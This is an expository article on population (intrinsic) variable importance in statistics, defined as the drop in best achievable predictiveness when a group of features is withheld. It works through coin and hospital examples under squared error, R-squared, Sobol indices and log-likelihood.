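# Variable importance as the loss in best achievable predictiveness when features are withheld

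## Prediction, features and two meanings of importance

Variable importance measures how much a feature, or a group of features, contributes to predicting an outcome. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have proposed many such measures, and they do not all describe the same thing. One of them compares the best predictive performance that any method could reach with all the features to the best that any method could reach without a given group. The drop is the group's population importance, also called intrinsic importance. It is a property of the population that the data come from and does not depend on any trained model.

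### Features, outcomes and prediction functions

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within 30 days of discharge. Each patient's age, diagnoses, earlier admissions and laboratory results are the features, X, also called covariates, predictors or regressors. The outcome to predict, Y, is 1 if the patient returns within 30 days and 0 if not. A prediction function f is any rule that turns a patient's features x into a number f(x), such as a risk of 0.2. A scoring card is a prediction function, and so is a trained model, which a learning algorithm produces from data.

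The patients in last year's records are a sample from a wider population, which includes patients the hospital has yet to admit. Mathematically, the population is a probability distribution P over pairs of features and outcomes. A model can fit last year's patients closely and do badly on next year's, so to judge a prediction function fairly, we have to consider how well it predicts across the population.

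Judging how well f predicts requires a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each prediction. The usual choice is squared error, (Y − f(X))². The expected loss of f is its average penalty over the whole population. It can't be observed directly, but the average penalty on patients whose data were not used to train f is an estimate of it.

For squared error there is one prediction function that no other can beat. It is the conditional mean, μ(x), the average outcome among all cases with features x. With a yes/no outcome it is simply a probability: if 30% of all patients with a certain record return, then μ(x) = 0.3 for that record. The expected loss of any other function f splits into two parts:

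E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − μ(X))²] + E[(f(X) − μ(X))²]

The cross term vanishes because, among patients with the same features, the errors Y − μ(X) average to zero. No algorithm can reduce the first part on the right without new features. The second part is the extra error from using f instead of μ, and it is zero only when the two agree.

This is why many learning algorithms, as different as linear regression, random forests (averages over many decision trees) and neural networks trained on squared error, all approximate the conditional mean μ. Zhao and Williamson (2026) point out in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* that the conditional mean, or a simple function of it, is still the best predictor under classification accuracy, log-likelihood loss and the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative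 case. Under absolute error, however, the best predictor is the conditional median.

If the hospital withholds a feature group s, its best predictor under squared error is the reduced conditional mean, μ₋ₛ(x), which is the average outcome given only the remaining features.

### Two questions about a costly test

Suppose the hospital is considering a new blood test for every patient at discharge. *Inference for model-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, 2022) gives a similar case, in which the costly item is extracting text from clinical notes to predict readmission. A hospital that asks whether such an item is important could mean two things. Fitted-model importance is how much the hospital's trained model relies on the item, and population importance is how much the item could add to the best possible prediction.

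The two meanings of importance can give completely different results, as a small invented example shows. Suppose the blood marker is low in a quarter of patients, normal in half and high in a quarter, and both abnormal levels are dangerous. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that the hospital's existing features carry no information about readmission.

| Marker level | Share of patients | Readmission rate | Straight-line model | Best prediction |
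|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Normal | 50% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| High | 25% | 30% | 20% | 30% |

A linear regression can only fit a steady rise or fall in risk as the marker increases. There is no such trend here, so the best straight line is flat and the model predicts 20% for everybody, with an expected squared error of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The conditional mean, which follows the actual rates, has an expected squared error of 0.15. The linear model therefore makes no use of the marker, even though the marker can remove 0.01 of the 0.16, about 6% of the variance in the outcome, and identifies a half of the patients who return three times as often as the other half.

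*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines one measure of a model's dependence on a feature, called "model reliance". It is the expected loss after scrambling the feature across cases, divided by the expected loss before. A value of 1 means no reliance, and a value of 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss. The linear model scores exactly 1 on the blood marker, while a model that predicts the true rates scores 0.17/0.15, or about 1.13, on the same marker and patients. Retraining the linear model without the marker would also show no dependence, since it would still predict 20% for everybody.

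Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, call this kind of gap model error. They distinguish it from estimation error, the noise that comes from scoring fitted models on a limited number of cases. More evaluation data would reduce the noise, but the marker's importance under the linear model would be just as wrong.

A model can also rely heavily on a feature that adds little to the best achievable predictiveness. If two laboratories report nearly identical versions of the same marker, a trained model may use only one of them and predict badly when that column is scrambled, although the other column could have replaced it with almost no loss. Another equally accurate model may rely on the other column. Statisticians call this disagreement between equally accurate models the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film about witnesses with conflicting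 accounts. To account for it, Fisher and colleagues report the range of reliance on a feature across all models that predict well, rather than the reliance of a single model.

The population question is the right one for the decision about the blood test, because the hospital's model does not yet include the test and the hospital can change the model. If the test's population importance is zero, the best possible prediction is just as good without it. Adding the test might still improve a particular model. For instance, a straight-line regression on a feature x improves when x² is added if the outcome depends on x², although x² holds no information that x lacks. With enough data, though, the hospital could get the same improvement from a more flexible learner instead of a new test. If the population importance is positive, it equals the gain for a hospital whose predictions are the best possible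 both with and without the test. An actual model can gain less or more than this. Zhao and Williamson show that, under squared error, the actual gain is larger when the model without the feature falls further short of its optimum than the model with the feature does. Neither the population importance nor the actual gain includes the price of the test. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen compare several population measures and, for decisions about acquiring data, likewise recommend the one that counts what a feature adds to all the other features.

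In the All of Us Research Program of the US National Institutes of Health, for example, researchers predicted which people would gain at least 10% of their body weight. *Inclusion of a multi-ancestry polygenic risk score into a machine learning weight gain prediction model* compares the AUC with and without each feature. Leaving out the genetic risk score lowered the AUC by about 0.02, and leaving out age at the start lowered it by about 0.06. A clinic can weigh the 0.02 against the cost of genotyping its patients, which it could hardly do with a measure of how heavily one particular model relied on the score.

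In other settings, the trained model is the proper object of study. Fisher and colleagues examined COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to judge the risk of reoffending. The concern is whether the score in use depends on race or sex, which the predictive potential of race in the population cannot show. They concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reached a similar view about Shapley values, a method of dividing credit among features. They found that one variant worked better for credit risk and another for biological discovery, and argued that no variant is best in general.

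### How the idea developed

Withholding a feature to see what is lost is an old practice in linear regression. Analysts fit the regression with all the features, refit it without one, and record the fall in R-squared, the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions explain. Darlington called this fall the feature's "usefulness" in 1968. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, notes that it ranks features in the same order as the t-tests in standard regression output. Its weakness, as the blood marker showed, is that a linear regression can capture only linear contributions. Grömping was not satisfied with the rival measures either, and wrote of the whole collection that "they all have a heuristic touch".

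More flexible algorithms predicted better and had their own importance measures. Users of random forests scrambled a feature's values and measured how much worse the predictions became, while users of neural networks combined the weights on the connections between a feature and the output. Measures calculated so differently are hard to compare, and most lacked a valid confidence interval.

van der Laan (2005), in *Statistical Inference for Variable Importance*, a working paper that a journal published in 2006, reversed the order of work. The usual practice was to fit a predictor and read the importance off the fit. He proposed to define the importance of each variable first, as a number that the population determines, and only then to derive a good estimator for it, with a p-value. His own measure was not a loss of predictive performance. It was an average difference in outcome between cases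 at one value of the feature and cases at a reference value, with the other features held equal. For the blood marker, high against normal, that difference is 20 percentage points. What later work kept was the principle that the definition comes before the algorithm.

Leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, extended the withholding of features to arbitrary learning algorithms. In *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016, journal version 2018), Lei, G'Sell and colleagues split the data in two. They train one model with all the features and another without feature j on the first half. On the second half, they record how much larger the reduced model's absolute error is for each case, and compute a confidence interval for the mean or median of these differences. In a simulation with 200 cases and 500 features, of which only five mattered, the lasso (a linear regression that drops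 weak features) selected 17 features. The LOCO intervals were well above zero for the five real ones and around zero for the other 12. The method requires almost no assumptions about the learner because the interval describes only the two models trained on the first half of the data, so with a linear learner it would miss the blood marker.

Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2017), in *Nonparametric variable importance assessment using machine learning techniques*, extended the classical R-squared comparison to the population by replacing its two fitted regressions with the two true conditional means, μ and μ₋ₛ. The result is the extra share of variance that the withheld features explain in the population, whatever the shape of the relationship. Doksum and Samarov had studied nonparametric versions of R-squared in 1995, but only with one family of smoothing estimators. The 2017 paper allowed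 any regression technique. It also corrected the bias caused by inserting machine-learning fits directly into the formula, which made confidence intervals possible. Feng, Williamson and colleagues (2018), in *Nonparametric variable importance using an augmented neural network with multi-task learning*, extended the approach to neural networks. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) published the final version of the R-squared paper in *Biometrics*.

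R-squared is an awkward measure for yes/no outcomes, where a researcher may care more about classifying or ranking cases correctly. Williamson's dissertation, *A unified approach to model-agnostic variable importance* (2019), extended the definition to a large class of performance measures that includes accuracy and AUC. It also proposed the labels "extrinsic" for a feature's importance to an algorithm and "intrinsic" for its importance in the population, and added a variant based on Shapley values for correlated features. *A General Framework for Inference on Algorithm-Agnostic Variable Importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) presented the general theory in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*. It defines importance as the gap between the best achievable predictiveness with and without the feature group, and provides confidence intervals and a valid test of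 whether that gap is zero.

Both titles contain the word "agnostic", which can mean two things. Many tools for explaining black boxes, meaning algorithms whose fitted form is too complicated for a person to read, are model-agnostic in the sense that they work on any trained model, though their output still describes that model. Population importance is model-agnostic in a stronger sense, because its definition involves no algorithm. Estimating it does require an algorithm, to approximate the unknown μ and μ₋ₛ. A hospital that used linear regression for both would estimate the importance of the blood marker at about zero, when the true value is 6% of the variance. A random forest trained on enough patients would come close to the true value.

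## The definition: best predictiveness with and without a group of features

In their general theory, Williamson and colleagues formally define population importance using a collection of prediction functions and a way to score each one to find the best.

### From a score to a difference

The score is the predictiveness V(f, P). It depends on a prediction function f and a population P, and it is higher when f predicts better in that population. Squared error fits this convention once it has a minus sign in front:

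V(f, P) = −E[(Y − f(X))²]

Zhao and Williamson keep the loss as it is and subtract in the opposite order, which gives the same importance.

V can also score something other than a prediction. In one example from Williamson and colleagues, f is a rule that decides from a patient's features whether to treat, and V is the average outcome if doctors followed that rule for everyone in the population. The importance of a group of features is then how much worse patients do, on average, under the best rule that cannot use those features than under the best rule that can use all the features.

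The collection of functions is called the function class F. Williamson and colleagues leave it almost unrestricted. It could contain, for instance, every function whose square has a finite average over the population. The subclass F₋ₛ consists of the functions in F that ignore the feature group s. A function f ignores s if f(u) = f(v) for any two cases u and v that agree on every feature outside s. *Nonparametric Assessment of Variable Selection and Ranking Algorithms* (Tang and Westling, 2023) gives an example with three features, where s contains the second and third. F₋ₛ then consists of the functions in F that depend on X₁ alone.

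Call the best function in F, the one with the highest predictiveness in P, f₀, and the best function in F₋ₛ, f₋ₛ. The population importance of the group is the difference between their scores:

ψₛ = V(f₀, P) − V(f₋ₛ, P)

In the literature, the two terms are called the oracle predictiveness and the residual oracle predictiveness, because finding either function exactly would require knowing P fully.

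Several functions may tie for the best, but this does not affect ψₛ, which depends only on their common score. There may also be no best function, in which case the definition still makes sense if the least upper bound of V over the class replaces the maximum. This could happen with the concordance index, a common measure in survival analysis. It is the probability that, of two people, the one who has the event earlier also has the higher risk score. Wolock, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing variable importance in survival analysis using machine learning*, knew of no general proof that a best function exists for this index.

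### An example with two coins

For example, let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let the probability that Y = 1 depend on both.

| X₁ | X₂ | Share of cases | Probability that Y = 1 | Best prediction without X₂ | Best prediction without X₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 25% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 25% | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

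Under squared error, f₀ is the conditional mean μ, which here is the fourth column. When Y is 1 with probability p and the prediction is p, the expected squared error is p(1 − p). For the four rows, this is 0.09, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.09, which average 0.15.

Without X₂, the first two rows look the same. Half of these cases have a probability of 0.1 and half have 0.3, so the best single prediction for them is 0.2. For the last two rows it is 0.8. In general, the reduced conditional mean is the average of the full one over the withheld features, given the features that remain:

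μ₋ₛ(x₋ₛ) = E[μ(X) | X₋ₛ = x₋ₛ]

The expected squared error is now 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for both values of X₁. Without X₁, the best predictions are (0.1 + 0.7)/2 = 0.4 when X₂ = 0 and (0.3 + 0.9)/2 = 0.6 when X₂ = 1, and the expected squared error is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The importance of X₂ is therefore 0.16 − 0.15 = 0.01, and that of X₁ is 0.24 − 0.15 = 0.09. As a check against the table, withholding X₂ moves every prediction by 0.1, whose square is 0.01, and withholding X₁ moves every prediction by 0.3, whose square is 0.09.

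These numbers are for squared error. Expressing them as shares of the outcome's variance only rescales them, to 4% and 36%, but other measures can change them more drastically. Under classification accuracy, for example, the second coin has no importance.

The function f₋ₛ is a new optimum, not f₀ with the withheld features set to a fixed value. Someone who kept f₀ and entered X₂ = 0 for every case would predict 0.1 and 0.7, while the best predictions from X₁ are 0.2 and 0.8. The expected squared error would be 0.17, and the second coin's importance would appear to be 0.02, twice its actual value.

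### Why importance is never negative and grows with the group

Every function that ignores s is also in F, so f₋ₛ is one of the candidates for f₀. Since f₀ is the candidate with the highest predictiveness, V(f₀, P) ≥ V(f₋ₛ, P), and ψₛ cannot be negative.

Extra features can't lower the best achievable predictiveness in a population, but trained models sometimes predict worse when they get more features. Estimates of importance can also fall below zero. In a simulation by Zhao and Williamson, a method that relies on fitted models gave average estimates between −0.005 and −0.002 for groups of pure noise features.

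Adding features to the withheld group never reduces the loss. Suppose that group t contains all the features in s and some others. A function that ignores t also ignores s, so F₋ₜ lies inside F₋ₛ. The best function in F₋ₜ therefore cannot beat the best in F₋ₛ, and ψₛ ≤ ψₜ. If we withhold both coins, the best prediction is 0.5 for everybody, the expected squared error is 0.25, and the loss is 0.10. This is more than the loss for either coin alone, and no group in the example has a larger loss.

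This affected how Tang and Westling compared feature-selection algorithms. If an algorithm's score is the importance of the group it selects, no algorithm can score higher than one that always selects every feature, so they also report the size of the selected group. For algorithms that rank features, they plot the importance of the top feature, then of the top two, and so on. The curve never falls, and it ends at the same height for every ranking, but it rises earlier for a good one. For example, ranking X₁ first gives 0.09 and then 0.10, while ranking X₂ first gives 0.01 and then 0.10.

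### Groups of features

The definition is the same when s contains several features. This is useful because features often become available or unavailable together. If a hospital stops taking blood at discharge, it loses every value from the sample at once, and the resulting loss in best achievable predictiveness is the importance of the whole group.

A group's importance is the sum of the losses from withholding its features one after another. Withholding X₂ loses 0.01, and then withholding X₁ as well loses a further 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09, so the importance of both coins together is 0.10. The coins' separate importances, 0.01 and 0.09, also add up to 0.10, because the coins are independent and each one shifts the probability by a fixed amount, whatever the other shows. In general, the separate importances of a group's features do not add up to the importance of the group.

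An example in *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) breaks the second condition. The coins are still fair and independent, but Y is 1 exactly when they differ. Both coins together predict Y perfectly, but with only one, the best prediction is 0.5 and the expected squared error is 0.25, the same as with neither. Each coin has an importance of 0.25, and so does the pair, so adding the separate values would count the same loss twice.

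Dependence between the coins can have the opposite effect. If the probabilities from the table stay the same but the coins always land the same way up, only the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. Each coin's result then determines the other's, so withholding just one does not increase the expected squared error. Withholding both raises it from 0.09 to 0.25, a loss of 0.16. A researcher who looked only at single features would conclude that neither coin mattered.

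Groups may also overlap. Zhao and Williamson simulated 800 features in 14 groups. Three of the groups together contained all 120 predictive features, and each predictive feature was in at least two of the three. Withholding any one of these three groups raised the mean squared error by an estimated 0.053 or so. Each figure correctly describes the effect of withholding that group, but the three can't be added because the groups share predictive features.

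### The population

The coins that always agree also show how much the importance depends on P. Their four conditional probabilities are the same as before and only the frequencies of the four combinations have changed, yet the importance of the first coin has dropped from 0.09 to zero. When Yasenov and Adams-Cohen define which features matter at all, they explicitly exclude differences in the outcome at combinations of features that cannot occur in the population.

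A less extreme change has a similar effect. Suppose the coins are independent again, but X₂ is 1 in only 10% of cases and still raises the probability by 0.2 when it is. The best predictions without it are now 0.12 and 0.72, and its importance is 0.0036, about a third of what it was. A rare condition can be serious for the patients who have it and still have little population importance, because it barely changes the prediction for most patients.

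A feature's importance can change with the choice of whom to include in the analysis. Wolock and colleagues studied HVTN 702, a trial of an HIV vaccine in South Africa, to find out which information from enrolment best predicts who will acquire HIV. Among all 5,384 participants in their analysis, sex assigned at birth had the largest estimated importance, consistent with infection rates of 4.3 per 100 person-years among women and 1.3 among men. When the researchers analysed women and men separately, sex had an importance of exactly zero, because everyone in each group has the same value. The features with the largest estimated importance were then those on sexual behaviour for men and those on sexual health, such as current infections, for women, although all the estimates for women were small. The estimates for men are uncertain because they rest on only 37 diagnoses.

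None of these rankings is more correct than the others. A team planning a trial for women needs the ranking for the female population, and a large importance value for sex in the mixed cohort is of no use to it.

### The function class

Raskutti and colleagues define a feature's relevance so that it depends on the population, the function class and the loss. Williamson and colleagues also include a function class, F, in their definition, but they make it so large that adding more functions cannot change either score. This holds if F already contains the best of all possible functions with the group and the best without it. Under squared error, this requires F to contain both μ and μ₋ₛ.

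Now restrict F to linear functions. The importance of the two coins stays as it was, because their conditional mean happens to be linear:

μ(x) = 0.1 + 0.6x₁ + 0.2x₂

The reduced means, 0.2 + 0.6x₁ and 0.4 + 0.2x₂, are linear as well.

In most populations the restriction does make a difference. It can reduce an informative feature's importance to zero, as it did with the blood marker, whose importance was 0.01 without the restriction. When Y is 1 exactly if the coins differ, the best linear function is the constant 0.5, so the importance of each coin, and of the pair, falls from 0.25 to zero. Often importance falls, but not to zero. In another simulation by Zhao and Williamson, the probability of the outcome followed an S-shaped logistic curve in two features. The population importance of each was 0.071, while the corresponding loss for linear models was 0.057.

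A restricted class can also do the reverse and give importance to a feature that adds no information, such as the square of another feature. Raskutti and colleagues let X₁ be uniform between −1 and 1, set X₂ = X₁², and let the outcome Y be equal to X₂. A linear function of both features predicts Y perfectly, since f(x) = x₂ is linear. Without X₂, the best straight line in x₁ is flat at 1/3, the mean of Y, and its expected squared error is the whole variance of Y:

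E[X₁⁴] − (E[X₁²])² = 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45 ≈ 0.089

X₂ therefore accounts for all the predictiveness within the linear class, but its importance in an unrestricted class is zero. The linear class overstates the loss from withholding X₂ because it contains the best function of all the features but not the best function without X₂.

A restricted class is still a reasonable choice when the prediction rule has to be restricted in practice. A hospital whose nurses add up points on a printed card may want to know how much predictiveness the best possible card would lose without a certain item. This loss is still a property of the population and not of any trained model, and it still can't be negative, since the proof only needed F₋ₛ to lie inside F. But it measures only the item's importance to such cards. To learn what information the item contains, the hospital has to let F include every function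 that might use it.

### The reference set

So far, we have compared all the features with all the features except those in s. "All the features" means those the researcher put into X, and the importance of s can change when that list changes. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (Williamson and Feng, 2020) assigns a best achievable predictiveness to every subset of the features, including the empty one. Two coins give four such values, and p features give 2ᵖ. An importance measure can compare any two of these values if one subset contains the other.

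vimp's *types of vims*, a guide to an R package for these calculations, lists the main options. Removing a feature from the full set, as ψₛ does, gives what the guide calls conditional importance. Adding the feature to an empty set gives its marginal importance. A researcher can also add it to a fixed set of background features, or average its contribution over all subsets, which gives its Shapley value. The choice between removing and adding makes no difference to the original coins, but it completely changes the result in the two variants.

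| Example | X₂ removed from both coins | X₂ added to no features |
|---|---|---|
| Independent coins | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Coins that always agree | 0 | 0.16 |
| Y = 1 when the coins differ | 0.25 | 0 |

The guide also compares the options on real data, using a feature that marks one subtype of HIV. The feature's estimated importance, measured by AUC, is 0.002 when it is removed and 0.013 when it is added, and the guide attributes the difference to the definitions. The standard errors are 0.056 and 0.107, so the estimates are far too noisy to show a difference, and the coin example is better evidence for one.

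Wolock and colleagues write the general case with two nested groups. Let r be a part of s. The importance of the features that are in s but not in r is

V(f₋ᵣ, P) − V(f₋ₛ, P)

Neither function uses the features in r. If r is empty, the formula reduces to ψₛ. If there are three features, with r = {1} and s = {1, 2}, the formula gives the importance of X₂ to someone who has X₃ but will never have X₁.

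In the main analysis of the vaccine trial, they used this freedom to measure each group of features against a very small background. The smaller model contained only geographic variables, and the larger one added the group in question. The result is how much the group improves on a simple model, not how much it would add to everything else the trial recorded. Sexual behaviour and sexual health, for example, may overlap in what they predict, and in this comparison the shared part counts towards the importance of each. Williamson and colleagues also used geographic variables as the background in their study of an HIV antibody.

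For the hospital, the appropriate background is the set of other features it will have when it makes the prediction. The blood marker might be far more valuable to a clinic that has only the patient's age than to a hospital that already records diagnoses and earlier admissions. It might instead be less valuable to the clinic if it is informative only in combination with a diagnosis.

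## Importance measured by squared error and by log-likelihood

The conditional mean is the best prediction function under both squared error and log-likelihood, so we can write the population importance under each as a formula in μ and μ₋ₛ.

### The share of variance that only the group can explain

Recall that the expected squared error of any prediction function f is that of μ plus the average squared distance between f and μ. Setting f = μ₋ₛ gives the cost of withholding a group:

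E[(Y − μ₋ₛ(X))²] − E[(Y − μ(X))²] = E[(μ(X) − μ₋ₛ(X))²]

The left side is the loss in best achievable predictiveness, and the right side is the average squared distance between the two conditional means.

Squared errors have awkward units, such as squared days, so analysts usually convert them to R-squared:

V(f, P) = 1 − E[(Y − f(X))²] / Var(Y)

Var(Y) is the expected squared error of someone who predicts the overall average for everybody. That prediction has an R-squared of 0, and a perfect one has an R-squared of 1. The population importance on this scale is

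ψₛ = E[(μ(X) − μ₋ₛ(X))²] / Var(Y) = E[Var(μ(X) | X₋ₛ)] / Var(Y)

The last form holds because μ₋ₛ is the average of μ among cases that agree on the remaining features, and the mean squared distance from an average is a variance. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) derives the same expression for adding a feature to any set of other features. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, show that scrambling a feature among cases that agree on all the others gives twice this quantity.

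ψₛ is the share of the outcome's variance that all the features together can explain but the remaining features cannot. The withheld group may explain this share only in combination with the other features. For example, if Y is 1 exactly when the two coins differ, each coin's share is 100%, although neither coin explains any of the variance alone.

In the original two-coin example, Var(Y) is 0.25 and the best expected squared error with both coins is 0.15, so R-squared is 0.40. The importance of X₁ is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36, and that of X₂ is 0.01/0.25 = 0.04. The other 60% of the variance is noise that can't be predicted from the two coins.

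### The difference between two linear regressions

In a large enough sample, a linear regression finds the best linear function of its features. The classical difference in R-squared between two nested regressions, with and without the group, therefore equals ψₛ if μ and μ₋ₛ are both linear, as they are for the coins. When μ is linear and feature j has the coefficient βⱼ, the importance of that feature is

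ψⱼ = βⱼ² E[Var(Xⱼ | X₋ⱼ)] / Var(Y)

A feature is therefore important only if it has a sizeable coefficient and some variation that the other features do not predict. The formula gives X₂ an importance of 0.2² × 0.25/0.25 = 0.04. If the coins always agree, X₁ determines X₂, so the conditional variance of X₂ is zero and X₂ has no importance, however large its coefficient.

Without linearity, the classical difference can be too small, as for the blood marker, or too large, as for the feature that was the square of another. For the squared feature, the difference is 1, the highest possible value, although ψₛ is 0.

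### The total Sobol index

Sensitivity analysis, a field that studies computer models, uses nearly the same formula. An engineer runs a simulation f with random inputs and wants to know which inputs cause most of the variation in its output. The mathematician Ilya Sobol' proposed splitting f into a constant, parts that depend on one input each, parts that depend on pairs of inputs, and so on. If the inputs are independent, the variances of these parts add up to the variance of the output. The share of an input's own part is its first-order Sobol index. Its total Sobol index also includes the shares of all the interactions in which it takes part. For a group s, the total index is

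Tₛ = E[Var(f(X) | X₋ₛ)] / Var(f(X))

If f is 1 when two fair coins differ and 0 otherwise, all of its variance comes from the interaction between the coins, so both first-order indices are 0 and both total indices are 1.

Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *An approximation theoretic perspective of Sobol' indices with dependent variables*, showed that Tₛ is also the smallest squared error that any function of the remaining inputs can have in approximating f, divided by the variance of f. They also proved that fixing the withheld inputs at some value, or at any function of the other inputs, never gives a smaller error. In the earlier coin example, setting the second coin to 0 doubled its apparent importance.

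Their result holds even when the inputs are dependent, whereas the usual interpretation of the indices as shares of variance requires independence. In one of their examples, f is the sum of two standard normal inputs with correlation ρ. For ρ = 0.5, the generalised shares are 0.75 for each input and −0.5 for the pair, and a negative share of variance is hard to interpret. The total index of each input is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, which still has a clear meaning because the best approximation of f without x₁ is 1.5x₂, and its squared error is a quarter of the variance of f.

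Huang and Joseph (2024), in *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices*, connected this to prediction. They proved that R-squared importance equals the total Sobol index when the outcome is a function of the features with no noise. With noise, the two have the same numerator if we take f to be μ, but the Sobol index divides by Var(μ(X)) and R-squared importance divides by Var(Y). Since Var(μ(X))/Var(Y) is the R-squared with all the features,

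ψₛ = Tₛ × R-squared

For the coins, Var(μ(X)) is 0.10, so the total indices are 0.9 and 0.1. Multiplying by 0.40 gives 0.36 and 0.04 again.

The connection depends on f being the conditional mean. If f is another model, its Sobol indices describe how its output varies with each input, whether or not that variation helps to predict Y. For example, a model that adds a random number to every prediction has a positive Sobol index for that number.

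Because the index includes interactions, it can detect effects that cancel out on average. Guo, Lee and Toulis (2025), in *ML-assisted Randomization Tests for Detecting Treatment Effects in A/B Experiments*, apply it to trials in which a business randomly shows each customer one of two website designs. They train one model with the design as a feature and one without, and divide the difference in squared error by the variance of the outcome. Suppose half the customers see each design, and the new design raises spending by $10 among new customers and lowers it by $10 among returning ones. If the two groups are equally large, the average effect is zero, but knowing the design still reduces the best expected squared error by 10² × 0.25 = 25 squared dollars.

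Guo and colleagues write the index as E[Var(Y | X)]/Var(Y), where X leaves out the treatment. When the outcome is noisy, this formula also includes the noise. If X₂ were the treatment in the coin example, the formula would give 0.16/0.25 = 0.64 instead of 0.04. They actually compute a difference in errors, which avoids this problem because the noise is in both errors and cancels.

### Log-likelihood and the deviance measure

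*MinShap* (2026) uses one formula for both squared error and log-likelihood. The best achievable predictiveness of a set of features is a constant minus the uncertainty about the outcome that remains when we know those features. This remaining uncertainty is the average conditional variance under squared error and an entropy under log-likelihood.

For a yes/no outcome Y, the log-likelihood loss of a predicted probability q is −log q if Y = 1 and −log(1 − q) if Y = 0. Machine-learning researchers usually call it cross-entropy. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than squared error does. If a patient returns to hospital when the predicted probability of return was 0.01, the loss is 4.6 with natural logarithms, compared with 0.69 for a prediction of 0.5. The corresponding squared errors are 0.98 and 0.25.

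Among cases in which Y is 1 with probability p, the expected loss of the prediction q is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The derivative of the expected loss with respect to q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), which is negative below p and positive above it. The best prediction is therefore q = p, the conditional mean. The expected loss there is the entropy of the outcome among these cases, which measures how uncertain the outcome is. The entropy is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and greatest when p is 0.5.

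Someone who knows only the base rate π, the overall share of cases with Y = 1, can do no better than an expected loss of H(Y) = −π log π − (1 − π) log(1 − π), the entropy of the outcome. Someone who knows the features can reach the conditional entropy H(Y | X), the average of the entropies at each value of X. The deviance measure is the share of H(Y) that a prediction function removes:

V(f, P) = 1 − (expected log-likelihood loss of f) / H(Y)

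The population importance is the difference between the two best values:

ψₛ = [H(Y | X₋ₛ) − H(Y | X)] / H(Y) = I(Y; Xₛ | X₋ₛ) / H(Y)

The numerator I(Y; Xₛ | X₋ₛ) is the conditional mutual information between the outcome and the group, given the remaining features. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from learning Xₛ when X₋ₛ is known. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the outcome and the group are conditionally independent (*Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space*, 2026). Researchers have long used this quantity to select features for machine learning. *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) uses it to choose which feature to acquire next for each case, and proves that it equals the best classifier's expected improvement in cross-entropy from one more feature.

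The numerator is also an average distance between μ and μ₋ₛ, as it was under squared error. The distance is now the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra expected loss from predicting μ₋ₛ when the true probability is μ:

μ log(μ/μ₋ₛ) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − μ₋ₛ))

The next table gives the best achievable values for the two coins, using natural logarithms. Another base would multiply all the log-likelihood losses by the same constant and would not change the deviance measure.

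| Features available | Expected squared error | R-squared | Expected log-likelihood loss | Deviance measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| X₂ only | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.673 | 0.029 |
| X₁ only | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.500 | 0.278 |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.468 | 0.325 |

Subtracting the value without a coin from the value with both gives a deviance importance of about 0.296 for X₁ and 0.047 for X₂.

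X₁ is nine times as important as X₂ under R-squared but only about six times as important under the deviance measure. For small differences, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is approximately (μ − μ₋ₛ)²/(2μ₋ₛ(1 − μ₋ₛ)), so the same change in the prediction produces a larger divergence when the probability is close to 0 or 1. Withholding X₂ replaces the true probabilities with 0.2 and 0.8, which gives a divisor of 0.32, while withholding X₁ replaces them with 0.4 and 0.6, which gives 0.48.

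### When the importances add up to the total

The R-squared importances, 0.36 and 0.04, add up to the total of 0.40, because each coin has its own term in the conditional mean and the variances of independent terms add up:

Var(μ(X)) = 0.6² × 0.25 + 0.2² × 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.01

Withholding a coin reduces the best achievable predictiveness by exactly that coin's term. The same is true for any number of independent features that do not interact, meaning that μ is a sum of one function per feature.

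The deviance importances add up to 0.343, more than the total of 0.325, although the coins are the same. Mutual information does have a rule for sums, the chain rule:

I(Y; X₁, X₂) = I(Y; X₁) + I(Y; X₂ | X₁)

Dividing by H(Y) gives 0.278 + 0.047 = 0.325. The 0.278 is what X₁ adds when there are no other features. Its importance, 0.296, is what it adds to X₂, so under log-likelihood X₁ adds more when X₂ is already known.

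The difference between the sum and the total has an exact form. Before division by H(Y), it is

I(X₁; X₂ | Y) − I(X₁; X₂)

The coins are independent, so I(X₁; X₂) is zero, but they are dependent among cases with the same outcome. When Y = 1, the first coin shows 1 in 80% of cases and the second in 60%. Both show 1 in 45% of these cases, rather than the 48% expected if they were independent. The information that the coins share once we know the outcome accounts for the surplus of 0.018.

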